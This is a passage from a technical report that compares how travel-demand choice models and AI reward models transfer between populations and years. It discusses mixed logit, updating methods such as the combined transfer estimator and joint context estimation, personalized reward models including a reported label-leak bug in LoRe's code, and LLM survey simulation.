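Here *b* is a set of taste coefficients, *V*ᵢ(*b*) is the score of option *i* for someone with those tastes, and *f*(*b*) describes how common those tastes are. The planner picks a shape for *f*, such as a bell curve, and estimates its centre and spread from people's choices.

In the earlier example of car and bus, suppose three quarters of commuters have a cost coefficient of −0.5 and the rest have one of −0.1. Then 32% of the first group and 70% of the second drive, which is 42% of all commuters. An ordinary logit model with the average coefficient of −0.4 predicts almost the same share, 41%. But if driving becomes €2 more expensive, the mixed model predicts that 28% will drive and the ordinary model predicts 24%, because a quarter of commuters barely react to the price.

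### Reweighting the mix

If the target population contains the same types of raters in different proportions, a modeller can reweight the types. Suppose one type prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and another does so 30% of the time. In a source population with a 70/30 mix, A wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of comparisons. In a target population with a 40/60 mix, it wins 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

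This calculation assumes that the modeller knows each type's share of the target population and that each type has the same preferences in both populations. An error of 10 percentage points in the shares moves the prediction by 5 points. If the first type prefers A only 60% of the time in the target population, A wins 42% of comparisons there instead of 50%.

Measured characteristics make the first assumption easier to meet. A census counts households with cars, for example, and Fox explains that planners forecast by adding up a model's predictions over a description of the future population. But because no census counts people who dislike spending money on travel, a planner who borrows a mixed logit model usually keeps the source population's distribution of tastes, which assumes that both populations have the same mix.

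### Random tastes in Toronto

Fox tested whether mixed logit helps a model transfer better over time, using the Toronto commuting surveys from 1986 and 2006. He started with the most detailed model, which already included car ownership, age and sex, and let sensitivity to cost and to driving time vary randomly between commuters. He gave both a triangular distribution because a normal distribution has no limits and would imply that some people prefer to pay more. The table shows the log-likelihoods.

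| Model and test data | Fixed tastes | Random tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 model on 1986 data | −285,611 | −285,499 |
| 1986 model on 2006 data | −391,658 | −441,564 |
| 2006 model on 2006 data | −388,455 | −388,321 |
| 2006 model on 1986 data | −287,147 | −287,143 |

Random tastes improved the fit to each model's own data by 112 and 134 points, but improved the transfer from 2006 to 1986 by only 4. They made the transfer from 1986 to 2006 worse by about 50,000 points, and the transfer index became negative. The thesis gives this difference as 44,526 points, which doesn't match its totals. Fox at first suspected a mistake, but his checks confirmed the calculation.

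The 1986 model with random tastes also predicted that a 10% rise in fuel costs would reduce the distance driven by about 2.3% in 1986, but by only 1.2% when Fox applied it to 2006. The 2006 model with random tastes predicted a 2.4% reduction.

Fox suggests that the 1986 model may have overfitted, but it is unlikely to have fitted only noise. Fox tied the spread of the cost coefficient to its mean, so the model had only one extra coefficient to estimate. That coefficient raised the log-likelihood by 112 points, whereas noise alone would raise it by about half a point on average.

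The model may instead have fitted a real pattern that was specific to 1986. Across commuters, the coefficient for a minute of driving ranged from about −0.072 to −0.002 in the 1986 model, but only from −0.036 to −0.032 in the 2006 model. The random tastes also overlapped with a term that made each extra dollar matter less on expensive trips. Adding them weakened that term in 1986 and made it statistically insignificant in 2006. The random tastes and the cost term may both reflect people who don't mind travel costs choosing to work far from home.

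Technical problems could also have contributed. Software limited Fox to at most 100 random draws per person for approximating the distributions, and to a sample of the possible destinations. Theory justifies sampling destinations for ordinary logit, but nobody had proved that it works for mixed logit.

Fox recommends that modellers hold back some of the source data and check whether random tastes help to predict it. This would reveal a model that had fitted noise, but not one that had fitted a pattern specific to 1986, because the held-back commuters would show the same pattern.

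This is one study of one city, but adding a measured characteristic, car ownership, to the Toronto models did improve every transfer between years. The planner could update car ownership to its 2006 level, whereas the model kept the 1986 distribution of tastes.

### Reward models for individual people

AI researchers have another reason to model differences among raters, because an assistant can give different people different answers. With the 70/30 mix above, giving everyone answer A matches their preference 65% of the time. Giving each type the answer it usually prefers raises this to 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 70% = 77%.

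Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe a way to do this without training a separate reward model for every person. They learn a small number of shared reward functions, *R*₁ to *R*_B, from everyone's comparisons. Person *u*'s reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum of these:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{uB}R_B(x,y)$$

For a new person, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights from a few of their comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) independently proposes almost the same design and calls the shared functions reward features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* presents a third version, which infers a person's reward from about ten responses.

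The table gives Bose and colleagues' published accuracy on people who had not taken part in training the shared functions.

| Dataset | New raters | Single reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied setting | 1,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 paid workers | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 participants | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each PersonalLLM user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, which suits LoRe because it also represents people as weighted mixtures. The result for summaries comes from real people but depends on the amount of training data. LoRe led the single model by 6.2 points with 100 comparisons from each training rater, but by 2.4 points with 150. The strongest evidence for personal reward models comes from PRISM, where LoRe gained 10 points from an average of about four examples per new user.

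Barreto and colleagues also simulated their raters. They defined 13 features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and assigned each rater a preference for or against each feature. With ten examples from a new rater, their model predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same number of examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. In a second experiment, eight or ten existing reward models served as the raters, and the researchers removed pairs on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. The method usually matched or beat a single model, but this result covers only pairs selected for disagreement.

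Their mathematical result applies to real raters too. For a given model, they derive a limit on how far its average error on new users can differ from its error on the training data. For large samples the limit is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where *m* is the number of raters, *n* is the number of comparisons from each, *W* is the variation in the model's errors within a rater's comparisons, and *B* is the variation between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only *W*/*n*. If *W* and *B* are equal, 10,000 comparisons from 100 raters give a limit about seven times as high as 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 raters. The result assumes that new users come from the same population as the raters, so it can't guarantee transfer from Americans to Indians. There is also a trade-off, because nobody can estimate a person's own weights from a single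 comparison.

### A test of the personal part

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much of a personal reward model's accuracy comes from its personal part. They split each rater's weights in two:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The first term is the same for every rater, and δᵤ is the rater's deviation from it. Setting every δᵤ to zero leaves a single shared reward model. If accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't fall, the personal terms do not improve predictions on those pairs.

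The researchers built the model on an existing reward model, whose internal features they kept fixed, and fitted it to 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 Community Alignment annotators. On Community Alignment, the existing model ranked 64% of held-out pairs correctly and the new one 67%. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This held when they stopped penalising large personal deviations, and when they looked only at annotators with at least 200 comparisons. On PRISM, too, a participant's own reward function predicted their choices no better than another participant's did.

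The shared part worked equally well on new annotators. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it to 140 of the annotators and tested it on the other 60, where it outperformed the existing model by 2.9 points. They then tried to adapt it to each new annotator.

| Comparisons from the new annotator | Shared part only | With personal adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
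| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adaptation never helped, although most of the losses were small enough to be due to chance. In another test, the researchers divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a shared model to each. The first half's model ranked 67.0% of the second half's pairs correctly, and the second half's own model ranked 67.2% correctly. The transfer index, measured relative to a coin flip, is 0.99.

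But the shared part did not transfer well between datasets. In one comparison, a version fitted to PRISM ranked 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs correctly, against 70.5% for one fitted to Community Alignment itself and 63.6% for the existing model. The corresponding index is 0.48. Modelling individual differences added nothing within either dataset, so a different mix of individual tastes probably does not explain this loss. The datasets also differed in their prompts, responses and ways of collecting judgments.

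### The error in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy, and they found an error in its released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the rejected response by its punctuation. The released code reached about 98% accuracy on held-out pairs. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model's.

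Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's creators, in private correspondence, attributed the discrepancy with the published figures to this error. It is still unclear how the error produced the published 71% on PRISM, because the punctuation would have helped the single reward model just as much, and that model scored only 61%. In any case, the PRISM figure is no longer good evidence that personal weights help. They didn't repeat the experiment on summaries, so its smaller gain remains, but it comes from just 20 new raters.

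LoRe overfitted much more clearly than Fox's decomposed model did. On Community Alignment, the corrected version of LoRe ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of new ones. Fox's model ranked 72.5% of its training pairs and 67% of new ones correctly.

### Could the test have missed real differences?

A method that finds no personal tastes might be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 invented raters, each designed to like some qualities of a response and dislike others. These raters disagreed on 37% of the response pairs. A shared model ranked 52% of held-out pairs correctly, while the raters' personal models ranked 91% correctly.

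In the second control, they kept PRISM's real responses but replaced the preference for one feature so that two groups of participants had opposite tastes. Test accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so each participant had made enough comparisons to reveal differences of this kind.

The planted differences were large, however. The weakest was half the size of the typical difference between two responses, measured by the model's internal features. A mild preference for a warmer tone might be much smaller. Even among the invented raters, the method matched only about half to their own tastes rather than someone else's.

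The test could also have missed tastes that the existing reward model's fixed features don't represent, or that aren't a weighted sum of those features. Eldagla and colleagues used only one reward model. They describe their result as a limit on what this method can recover, not as evidence that people want the same things.

The result also doesn't rule out differences between countries. The researchers kept only English comparisons from Community Alignment, which removed most of the dataset's variation in language. Group differences are also easier to detect than individual ones. If a person chooses the longer answer in half of 225 comparisons, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. For 200 people with 225 comparisons each, it is about 0.2 points if their choices are independent. A company could reliably measure a two-point difference between countries even if it could never tell which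 individuals were responsible.

### Predicting opinions in countries left out of training

Researchers have tested measured characteristics more directly with opinion surveys. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the percentage of a country's respondents who chose each answer in the World Values Survey. They trained on 46 countries and tested on eight African countries and 11 medium-income countries, two of which are also among the eight.

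The table shows how closely the predictions of one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, matched the real answers to questions it had seen in training. A score of 1 is a perfect match. As a control, the researchers replaced the country's name in the question with another chosen at random.

| Countries tested | Before training | After training, random country named | After training, correct country named |
|---|---|---|---|
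| African | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-income | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |

Training helped a lot, but about three quarters of the improvement remained when the question named the wrong country, so the model had mostly learned how people in general answer these questions. It scored worse on new questions, at about 0.78 for both groups, and the country's name mattered even less.

The models' predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that language models' answers were much less diverse than people's, and proposed a correction that widens the spread of the models' answers without changing the average. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on surveys can itself erase differences between cultures. Such a model could score well on average and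 still underestimate the differences a company needs to know about.

Results also depend on the language model. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared real and simulated averages across the 27 EU countries and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 for a Claude model and 0.19 to 0.48 for a GPT model, depending on the outcome.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that language models' advantage at the individual level disappeared when they were compared with simpler methods, such as looking up how people with the same demographics had answered. A company should therefore check whether a table of average answers by age and country works just as well before building anything more elaborate.

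*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) tested transfer to new groups within the United States. It measured a model's excess error, which is how much further its predicted answers were from real answers than repeated samples of real people were from each other. Fine-tuning removed about 47% of this error for the 22 groups used in training and about 45% for age groups, which the training data had not identified. This is an easier test than predicting a new country, because young Americans also belong to the regions, parties and education groups that the model had learned about.

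### Predicting opinions in other years

Suh and colleagues also tested their models on survey waves left out of training, but those waves covered different topics, so this mainly tested how well the models handled new questions. They list changes in opinion over time as an open problem.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tested transfer across time more directly, using the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for their opinions since 1972. They removed all the answers to a question from certain years and predicted them from the remaining data. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen positive answer above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing would score 0.5.

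The model scored 0.852 when the missing year came after all the years with data on that question, 0.868 when it fell between them and 0.842 when it came before them. It scored only 0.701 on questions that had never appeared in the survey. To estimate public opinion, Kim and Lee weighted the individual predictions so that the respondents represented the whole population, a method much like the reweighting of rater types above.

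The model was trained on the same respondents' answers to other questions from the missing year, so these are not forecasts for a population that nobody has surveyed. When Kim and Lee shuffled what the model had learned about each respondent, its score fell from 0.857 to 0.720. Shuffling what it had learned about each year lowered the score only to 0.849.

Without such answers, language models seem to be worse at tracking changes in a country's values than at describing those values at one moment. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reached this conclusion by comparing models' descriptions of national values with repeated surveys in 40 countries. A company that wants to apply Kim and Lee's method to its current users would have to ask them some questions first.

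## Which updating methods improved borrowed travel models?

A planner who can afford a few hundred local interviews can use them to correct a borrowed model, even if they are too few to build a good local one. Transport researchers have mainly used five updating methods. The table shows what each method requires, based on descriptions by Rossi and Bhat and by Sikder and colleagues.

| Method | Needed from the source | Needed from the target | What the populations must share |
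|---|---|---|---|
| New constants | Coefficients | Total shares | Taste coefficients and scale |
| Transfer scaling | Coefficients | Small sample of choices | Ratios between taste coefficients |
| Bayesian updating | Coefficients and standard errors | Small sample of choices | All the updated coefficients |
| Combined transfer estimator | Coefficients and standard errors | Small sample of choices | Nothing exactly, but their coefficients should be close |
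| Joint context estimation | Original survey data | Small sample of choices | Whichever coefficients the planner treats as common |

### Correcting the constants and the scale

The simplest method keeps every taste coefficient and adjusts the constants until the model reproduces the target city's actual shares. If a share *S* of people choose option *i* and the model predicts Ŝ, the new constant is

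$$c_i^{new} = c_i^{old} + \ln\frac{S_i}{\hat{S}_i}$$

The planner repeats this until the predicted and actual shares match. In the earlier example where only the car constant differed, the borrowed model predicted that 41% of commuters would drive, but 54% did. The formula raises the car constant by 0.28 and lowers the bus constant by 0.25, so the car constant rises by about 0.5 relative to the bus constant, which was the true difference.

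Ticket sales and traffic counts are enough for this method, so it may not require interviews. Rossi and Bhat find that even this simple correction typically makes a borrowed model transfer better. However, the correction can't fix a wrong cost coefficient.

Transfer scaling also adjusts the scale. The planner fits new constants and a single multiplier μ to the local sample and keeps the source's taste coefficients *b*:

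$$V_i = c_i^{new} + \mu\,(b_{time} \cdot time_i + b_{cost} \cdot cost_i + \dots)$$

In Rossi and Bhat's example, the source model has coefficients of −0.02 for a minute in a vehicle, −0.05 for a minute walking or waiting, and −0.15 for a unit of cost. The local sample gives a multiplier of 1.5, so the coefficients become −0.03, −0.075 and −0.225. People in the target area respond more strongly to all three, but a minute walking or waiting still counts 2.5 times as much as a minute in a vehicle.

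The method's main attraction is that it requires estimating so few numbers. For the same reason, it cannot correct a difference in relative tastes, for example if people in the target area care more about waiting time and less about cost. A planner can use separate multipliers for different groups of variables, but each one requires more local data. If every coefficient has its own multiplier, the result is a local model.

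Giving a transferred model new constants and scales may often be enough. Xie and colleagues cite Badoe and Miller's 1995 work on Toronto and a 1994 study by Algers and colleagues for the finding that these two corrections remove much of the error.

### Averaging the old and new coefficients

Bayesian updating can change every coefficient separately. The planner fits a complete model to the local sample and averages its coefficients with the source's, giving more weight to the more precise estimate:

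$$\beta_{new} = \frac{\beta_s/\sigma_s^2 + \beta_t/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_s^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

βₛ and βₜ are the source and local estimates, and σₛ and σₜ are their standard errors. Suppose the source model has a time coefficient of −0.040 with a standard error of 0.005, and the local sample gives −0.060 with a standard error of 0.015. The source's standard error is a third as large, so its estimate gets nine times the weight, and the average is −0.042. The local interviews suggested a coefficient 50% larger than the source's, but they move it by only 5%.

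The formula assumes that the two estimates differ only because of sampling error and that there is no transfer bias, which is the true difference between the two populations' coefficients. The best combined estimate is −0.042 if this assumption holds. Otherwise, the source's small standard error only shows how precisely the planner knows another city's coefficient, and a bigger source survey would make the combined estimate worse by giving that coefficient even more weight.

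Moshe Ben-Akiva and Denis Bolduc proposed a remedy in 1987, the combined transfer estimator. It treats transfer bias as a second source of error in the borrowed coefficient and adds the squared difference between the two estimates to the source's variance:

$$\beta_{new} = \frac{\beta_s/(\sigma_s^2 + d^2) + \beta_t/\sigma_t^2}{1/(\sigma_s^2 + d^2) + 1/\sigma_t^2} \qquad d = \beta_t - \beta_s$$

In the example, *d*² is 0.0004, which is 16 times the source's variance of 0.000025. The source estimate now gets about half as much weight as the local one, and the new coefficient is −0.053.

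Ben-Akiva, Bolduc and Pene (1995), in *The Combined Estimator Approach to Model Transferability and Updating*, show that combining the borrowed and local estimates is more accurate than using the local estimate alone when the transfer bias is relatively small. They measure accuracy by mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error. Combining the estimates introduces a little transfer bias but reduces the large random error in the local estimate.

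The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of four estimates of the time coefficient. The calculation uses the standard errors from the example and assumes normally distributed sampling errors.

| True difference between the cities | Source estimate unchanged | Local estimate alone | Bayesian updating | Combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
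| 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

Bayesian updating is the most accurate method when the cities are alike, but its error keeps growing as they diverge, and it does worse than the local estimate once the true difference exceeds about 0.016. The combined estimator is more accurate than the local estimate until the difference reaches about 0.023. Beyond that, it does at most about 11% worse than the local estimate, because it gives the source very little weight when the observed difference is large.

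### Why a noisy sample exaggerates the bias

The planner doesn't know the true difference Δ between the cities and has to use the observed difference *d*, which also contains the sampling errors of both estimates. On average, its square is

$$E[d^2] = \Delta^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_t^2$$

If the two cities had identical coefficients, *d*² would still average 0.00025 in this example, as if the coefficients differed by about 0.016. This apparent bias grows as the local sample gets noisier. When the local estimate is very poor, *d*² tends to be about as large as the local variance, so the combined estimator gives the two estimates roughly equal weight even if the source estimate is nearly perfect. This is why the combined estimator's typical error in the first row of the table is 0.011, more than twice that of Bayesian updating.

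The observed difference of 0.020 is only 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Subtracting the expected noise of 0.00025 from the squared difference of 0.0004 leaves 0.00015. If we used 0.00015 as the estimate of squared bias, the new coefficient would be −0.049 instead of −0.053.

A difference in scale also counts as bias here. Both averaging methods treat each coefficient's gap separately, even though one multiplier would explain all the gaps.

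### Fitting one model to both surveys

For joint context estimation, the planner goes back to the source city's original survey and fits a single model to the choices recorded in both cities. Planners use the same technique to combine real trips with answers about hypothetical ones. In the joint model, the source and target have the utility functions

$$V^s = c^s + \beta x + \alpha^s z \qquad V^t = \mu\,(c^t + \beta x + \alpha^t z)$$

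The taste coefficients are the same in both cities for features *x* but differ for features *z*. The target city also has its own constants and scale μ.

To decide which coefficients the cities should share, Rossi and Bhat suggest fitting the "difference" coefficients described earlier and removing those that are not statistically significant. If every difference coefficient stays in the model and the amount of noise can also differ between cities, the source survey contributes nothing and the result is a local model.

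A small local sample makes this test unreliable. In the example, the estimated time coefficients would have to differ by more than 0.031 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were 0.020, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the planner would treat the coefficient as common and get roughly the Bayesian answer, since pooling the surveys, like Bayesian updating, gives more weight to the more informative one. Joint estimation is therefore still subject to transfer bias, but unlike Bayesian updating, it lets the planner correct the scale and any clearly different coefficients while sharing the rest.

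It can also fill a gap in the local data. If the local survey didn't cover a variable, the planner can take its coefficient from the source survey, as long as it is reasonable to assume the variable has the same effect in both cities.

The main obstacle is getting the source data. Agencies often publish a model's coefficients without the survey behind them. The national guidebook of American parameters doesn't provide the standard errors either, so its users can apply only simple transfer or, with a small sample, transfer scaling. Rossi and Bhat also consider joint estimation the transfer method that requires the most effort and expertise.

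### The danger of borrowing only some coefficients

All five methods start from a complete source model. Rossi and Bhat call the common shortcut of copying only a few of its coefficients "risky".

They give the example of a model with three variables, one of which hasn't been measured in the target area. The planner can't delete that variable and keep the rest, because the other coefficients and the constant were correct only when it was included. In the earlier example of comfort on public transport, copying the true cost coefficient of −0.4 into a model without comfort would overstate travellers' reluctance to use the more expensive, more comfortable services.

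A variable with the same name can mean different things in two places. If one region's "low income" band ends at $30,000 and another's at $40,000, a coefficient estimated for one band doesn't apply to the other. Matching the cutoffs doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same income buys less where living costs are higher. Rossi and Bhat advise planners to check the definitions before choosing a source model, and to adjust cost coefficients for differences in the cost of living.

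A "complete model" here means one component of a forecasting system, such as the model of travel mode. A region with enough data on how many trips people make can estimate its own model of trip numbers and borrow the mode model from elsewhere.

### Which method did best on real data?

Karasmaa compared four methods for transferring travel models from Helsinki to Turku, using surveys from 1995 and 1997. She repeated the comparison with six sizes of local sample and judged each result against models fitted to all the Turku data. Joint context estimation predicted best in almost all cases. It was particularly useful when the true coefficients differed a lot between the cities, or when only some of the coefficients were precise.

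A study from Iran also supports joint estimation. Nohekhan, Samimi and Zahedian (2022), in *Spatial Transferability of a Daily Activity Type and Duration MDCEV Model*, took a model that predicts which activities people do in a day and for how long, and transferred it from Shiraz to Mashhad. The Shiraz data came from 1999 and the Mashhad data from 1994, so the transfer also went back five years. They used local samples ranging from 1% of the Mashhad data (about 500 people) to 50%, and drew five samples of each size. They tested the models on people whose choices they had not used for estimation.

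Almost 80% of the coefficients differed significantly between Shiraz and Mashhad. Joint estimation needed 20% of the local data to fit as well as a model built on the full Mashhad sample. The combined estimator needed 40% and Bayesian updating 50%, while transfer scaling never fit as well. Surprisingly, joint estimation with 20% of the local data slightly outperformed the full Mashhad model. That model had about 200 coefficients fitted to data from about 49,000 people, so it should contain little sampling noise for the Shiraz data to reduce. The joint model's more flexible specification may partly explain why it fit better.

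Nohekhan and colleagues also tested a scenario in which everyone was ten years older and car ownership was 50% higher. The table shows how far each model's predicted minutes per day were from those of the full local model, summed over the ten activities. All the models except simple transfer used 10% of the local data.

| Method | Total difference from the full local model |
|---|---|
| Simple transfer | 238 minutes |
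| New constants | 205 minutes |
| Local model fitted to the 10% sample | 171 minutes |
| New constants and scale | 118 minutes |
| Bayesian updating | 110 minutes |
| Combined transfer estimator | 94 minutes |
| Joint context estimation | 55 minutes |

New constants barely helped, which fits the earlier evidence that they correct predictions of current shares better than predictions of how people respond to change. The local model fitted to the small sample was worse than four of the updated models. These figures are only a rough guide. Each set of predictions should add up to the 1,440 minutes in a day, but the full local model's add up to 1,384. Nohekhan and colleagues also write in their conclusion that the combined estimator came closer to the local model in this scenario than joint estimation did, but their published predictions clearly favour joint estimation.

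### Where Bayesian updating works and where it fails

In *Spatial Transferability and Updating Analysis of Mode Choice Models in Developing Countries*, Santoso and Tsunokawa (2005) compared four updating methods using small samples of three sizes. Updating the constants, updating both the constants and the scale, and using the combined estimator generally improved transfer significantly, but Bayesian updating did not.

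Flavia and Choudhury (2019) updated models of whether households in Dhaka own cars, motorcycles or bicycles (*Temporal Transferability of Vehicle Ownership Models in the Developing World*). They fitted the original models to 655 households surveyed in 2005 and updated them with random samples from a 2010 survey of 18,084 households. The combined estimator again did better than Bayesian updating.

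This case was unusual because the smaller updating samples contained 3,616 households, more than five times as many as the source survey. Bayesian updating must therefore have already given the local data most of the weight, and the combined estimator did better by giving them even more. A model fitted only to the 3,616 local households might have done just as well.

Some of the transfer bias in Dhaka may also have come from the surveys. The average number of licensed drivers per household rose from 0.16 to 1.10 in five years, while the share of households with a vehicle stayed at about 10%. In the logit model, only the effect of licensed drivers differed significantly between the two years. Flavia and Choudhury consider the rise unsurprising given Dhaka's economic growth, but a change in how people understood or answered the question could produce the same pattern.

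In one of the earliest tests, according to Rossi and Bhat, Bayesian updating was the best of the methods that Atherton and Ben-Akiva tried on their Washington model, which showed no sign of large transfer bias and needed little correction. Galbraith and Hensher found that Bayesian updating also improved their Sydney models, even though tests there rejected the hypothesis of equal coefficients.

These results broadly agree with the arithmetic of the time coefficient. Averaging works well if the populations are nearly alike, but the borrowed model then needs little correction. If they differ, the planner needs a method that allows for the difference. Rossi and Bhat nevertheless find no consensus on the best method for models of travel mode, and advise planners to try all the methods their data allow.

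### Updating a model with random tastes

Updating is harder for mixed logit models, because a small sample contains little information about how widely tastes vary. In 2021, Xie and colleagues developed early stopping Bayesian data assimilation to update these models.

The procedure starts from the source model's distribution of tastes and adjusts it to the local choices over many rounds. It regularly checks how well the model predicts a second set of local choices that isn't used for fitting. If the predictions haven't improved for 200 rounds, it stops and returns to the version that predicted best. Without this check, the model could keep fitting chance patterns in the small local sample. Stopping early leaves the result somewhere between the source model and a full fit to the local data, much as averaging puts an ordinary coefficient between its source and local estimates.

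Xie and colleagues tested the method on hypothetical car purchases in California and on real trips in London. In California, they fitted the source model to 1,484 choices by 100 people, then adapted it to 300 choices by 20 people and to 75 choices by five. In London, they started with 8,331 trips of all kinds and narrowed the target in three steps, first to commuting, then to commuting in the morning peak, and finally to morning-peak commuting by people aged 26 to 35 with middle incomes. The model from each step was the source for the next. They had only 26 trips for adapting the final model.

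The method gave more accurate predictions than using the source model unchanged, fitting a new model to the small sample, or updating without early stopping. It also more often produced coefficients with plausible signs and sizes.

The tests were easier than a transfer to a new city would be. The small California samples were random subsets of the same 100 people, so there was no true difference in tastes to overcome, and the source model had already been trained on the test choices. The London groups also came from the original sample. The method also needs more local data than its training samples suggest, because the program needed another 27 trips to determine when to stop training on the 26. Xie and colleagues didn't compare the method with transfer scaling, the combined estimator or an ordinary joint model, so it is unclear whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

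### How much local data is enough?

Santoso and Tsunokawa recommend at least 400 observations for updating a model of travel mode, but this can't be a general rule because the number needed depends on how many coefficients the planner has to estimate and how rare some choices are. In Nagoya, only 3% of commuters took the bus in 2001, so a sample of 400 would include about 12 bus users. Nohekhan and colleagues' much larger model was still far off with data from about 500 people. The table shows the average gap, across activities, between joint estimation's predictions for their ageing scenario and the full local model's.

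| Share of the Mashhad data used | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29.8% |
| 5% | 15.0% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10%, or roughly 5,000 people. Accuracy also varied widely between activities, which the average doesn't show. With 10% of the data, predictions were off by 3.7% for time at work and 22.5% for shopping.

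A planner with enough local data no longer needs the old model. In a 2020 study of commuting in Nagoya, Sanko combined large samples from older surveys with recent samples of various sizes. He recommends using only the recent data if there are many observations, and transfer scaling or joint estimation if there are few. The better of those two depends on how much conditions have changed and how large the older sample is. His models left out travel cost because earlier work in Nagoya had failed to estimate sensible coefficients for it, so the study provides little evidence about which method best preserves responses to prices.

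Sanko's study also shows a practical drawback of the two averaging methods. The planner must first fit a complete model to the recent sample, which may be impossible if, for instance, nobody over 65 in the sample took the bus. Joint estimation can estimate the age effect from the pooled data, and transfer scaling can keep the old coefficient.

The choice between a small local model and a borrowed one comes down to the same comparison as in the example. For a single coefficient, the unchanged source estimate is more accurate than the local one if

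$$\sigma_s^2 + \Delta^2 < \sigma_t^2$$

Suppose the local standard error of 0.015 came from 400 interviews. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the local estimate would need about 1,800 interviews to match the borrowed one if the true difference were 0.005, 720 if it were 0.010, and only about 210 if it were 0.020. Rossi and Bhat make the same point without numbers. They generally prefer a local model where there is enough data, but warn that a model based on an inadequate local sample isn't necessarily better than a borrowed one.

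Transfer scaling is a sensible minimum for a planner with a few hundred interviews, since it estimates few parameters and corrects two things that often differ between populations. Bayesian updating makes sense only with good reason to think the two populations share the same tastes. If they may not, joint estimation has the best record when the source survey is available. When only the source model's coefficients and standard errors are available, the combined estimator is the natural substitute. With several thousand interviews, a model estimated only on local data can compete with all these methods, unless it has as many coefficients as the Mashhad model.

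The planner has to judge the transfer bias from the same small sample that made borrowing necessary. A few hundred interviews can rule out a very large difference in a coefficient, but they often can't distinguish a moderate difference from none. Holding back some of the interviews to compare the updated models would help, but it would leave fewer for the updating.

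## Which updating methods improve borrowed reward models?

Suppose the company with the American reward model has collected 500 comparisons from Indian users. That is probably too few to train a good reward model from scratch, but may be enough to correct the borrowed one. Each of the travel planners' methods has a rough counterpart for reward models. The pairings in the table are inferences from the formulas, not findings from either field.

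| Travel method | Closest counterpart for a reward model | What the local comparisons determine |
|---|---|---|
| New constants | Add terms for a few broad traits, such as length | One weight per trait |
| Transfer scaling | Also multiply the borrowed score by a constant | The trait weights and one multiplier |
| Bayesian updating | Fine-tune with a penalty for leaving the source weights | Small changes to every weight |
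| Combined transfer estimator | The same, with a penalty that reflects how much populations differ | Larger changes where populations differ more |
| Joint context estimation | Train on both populations' comparisons, with a shared part and a separate part for each | The target population's own part |

### Correcting a few traits

Since reward models have no constants for individual options, the nearest equivalent is to keep the borrowed score *r* and add terms for a few traits that many responses share:

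$$r_{new} = r + a_1 \cdot length + a_2 \cdot refusal + \dots$$

Suppose one response in every pair is 100 words longer than the other. The American model gives the longer one a 65% chance of winning, but Indian users choose it 55% of the time. These percentages correspond to reward leads of 0.62 and 0.20 points, so the engineers should subtract 0.42 points from the model's reward for every 100 words in a response. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of this correction is about 0.14.

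Correcting for rarer traits takes more data. If only 5% of 200 random pairs contrast a refusal with an answer, the correction for refusals depends on ten choices. Engineers can avoid this problem by picking pairs that differ in the traits they want to correct for.

The method has the same weakness as new constants in travel models. Longer responses often contain more useful detail, so if Indian users dislike padding but value detail, a length penalty will lower the scores of both padded and detailed responses.

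### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive number can greatly improve the predicted probabilities, although it leaves all rankings, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. In the earlier example of raters with half the scale, the borrowed model gave one response a two-point lead in every pair. Halving the scores there raises the log-likelihood version of the transfer index from 0.26 to 1. Two hundred such pairs are enough to estimate the multiplier of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.08.

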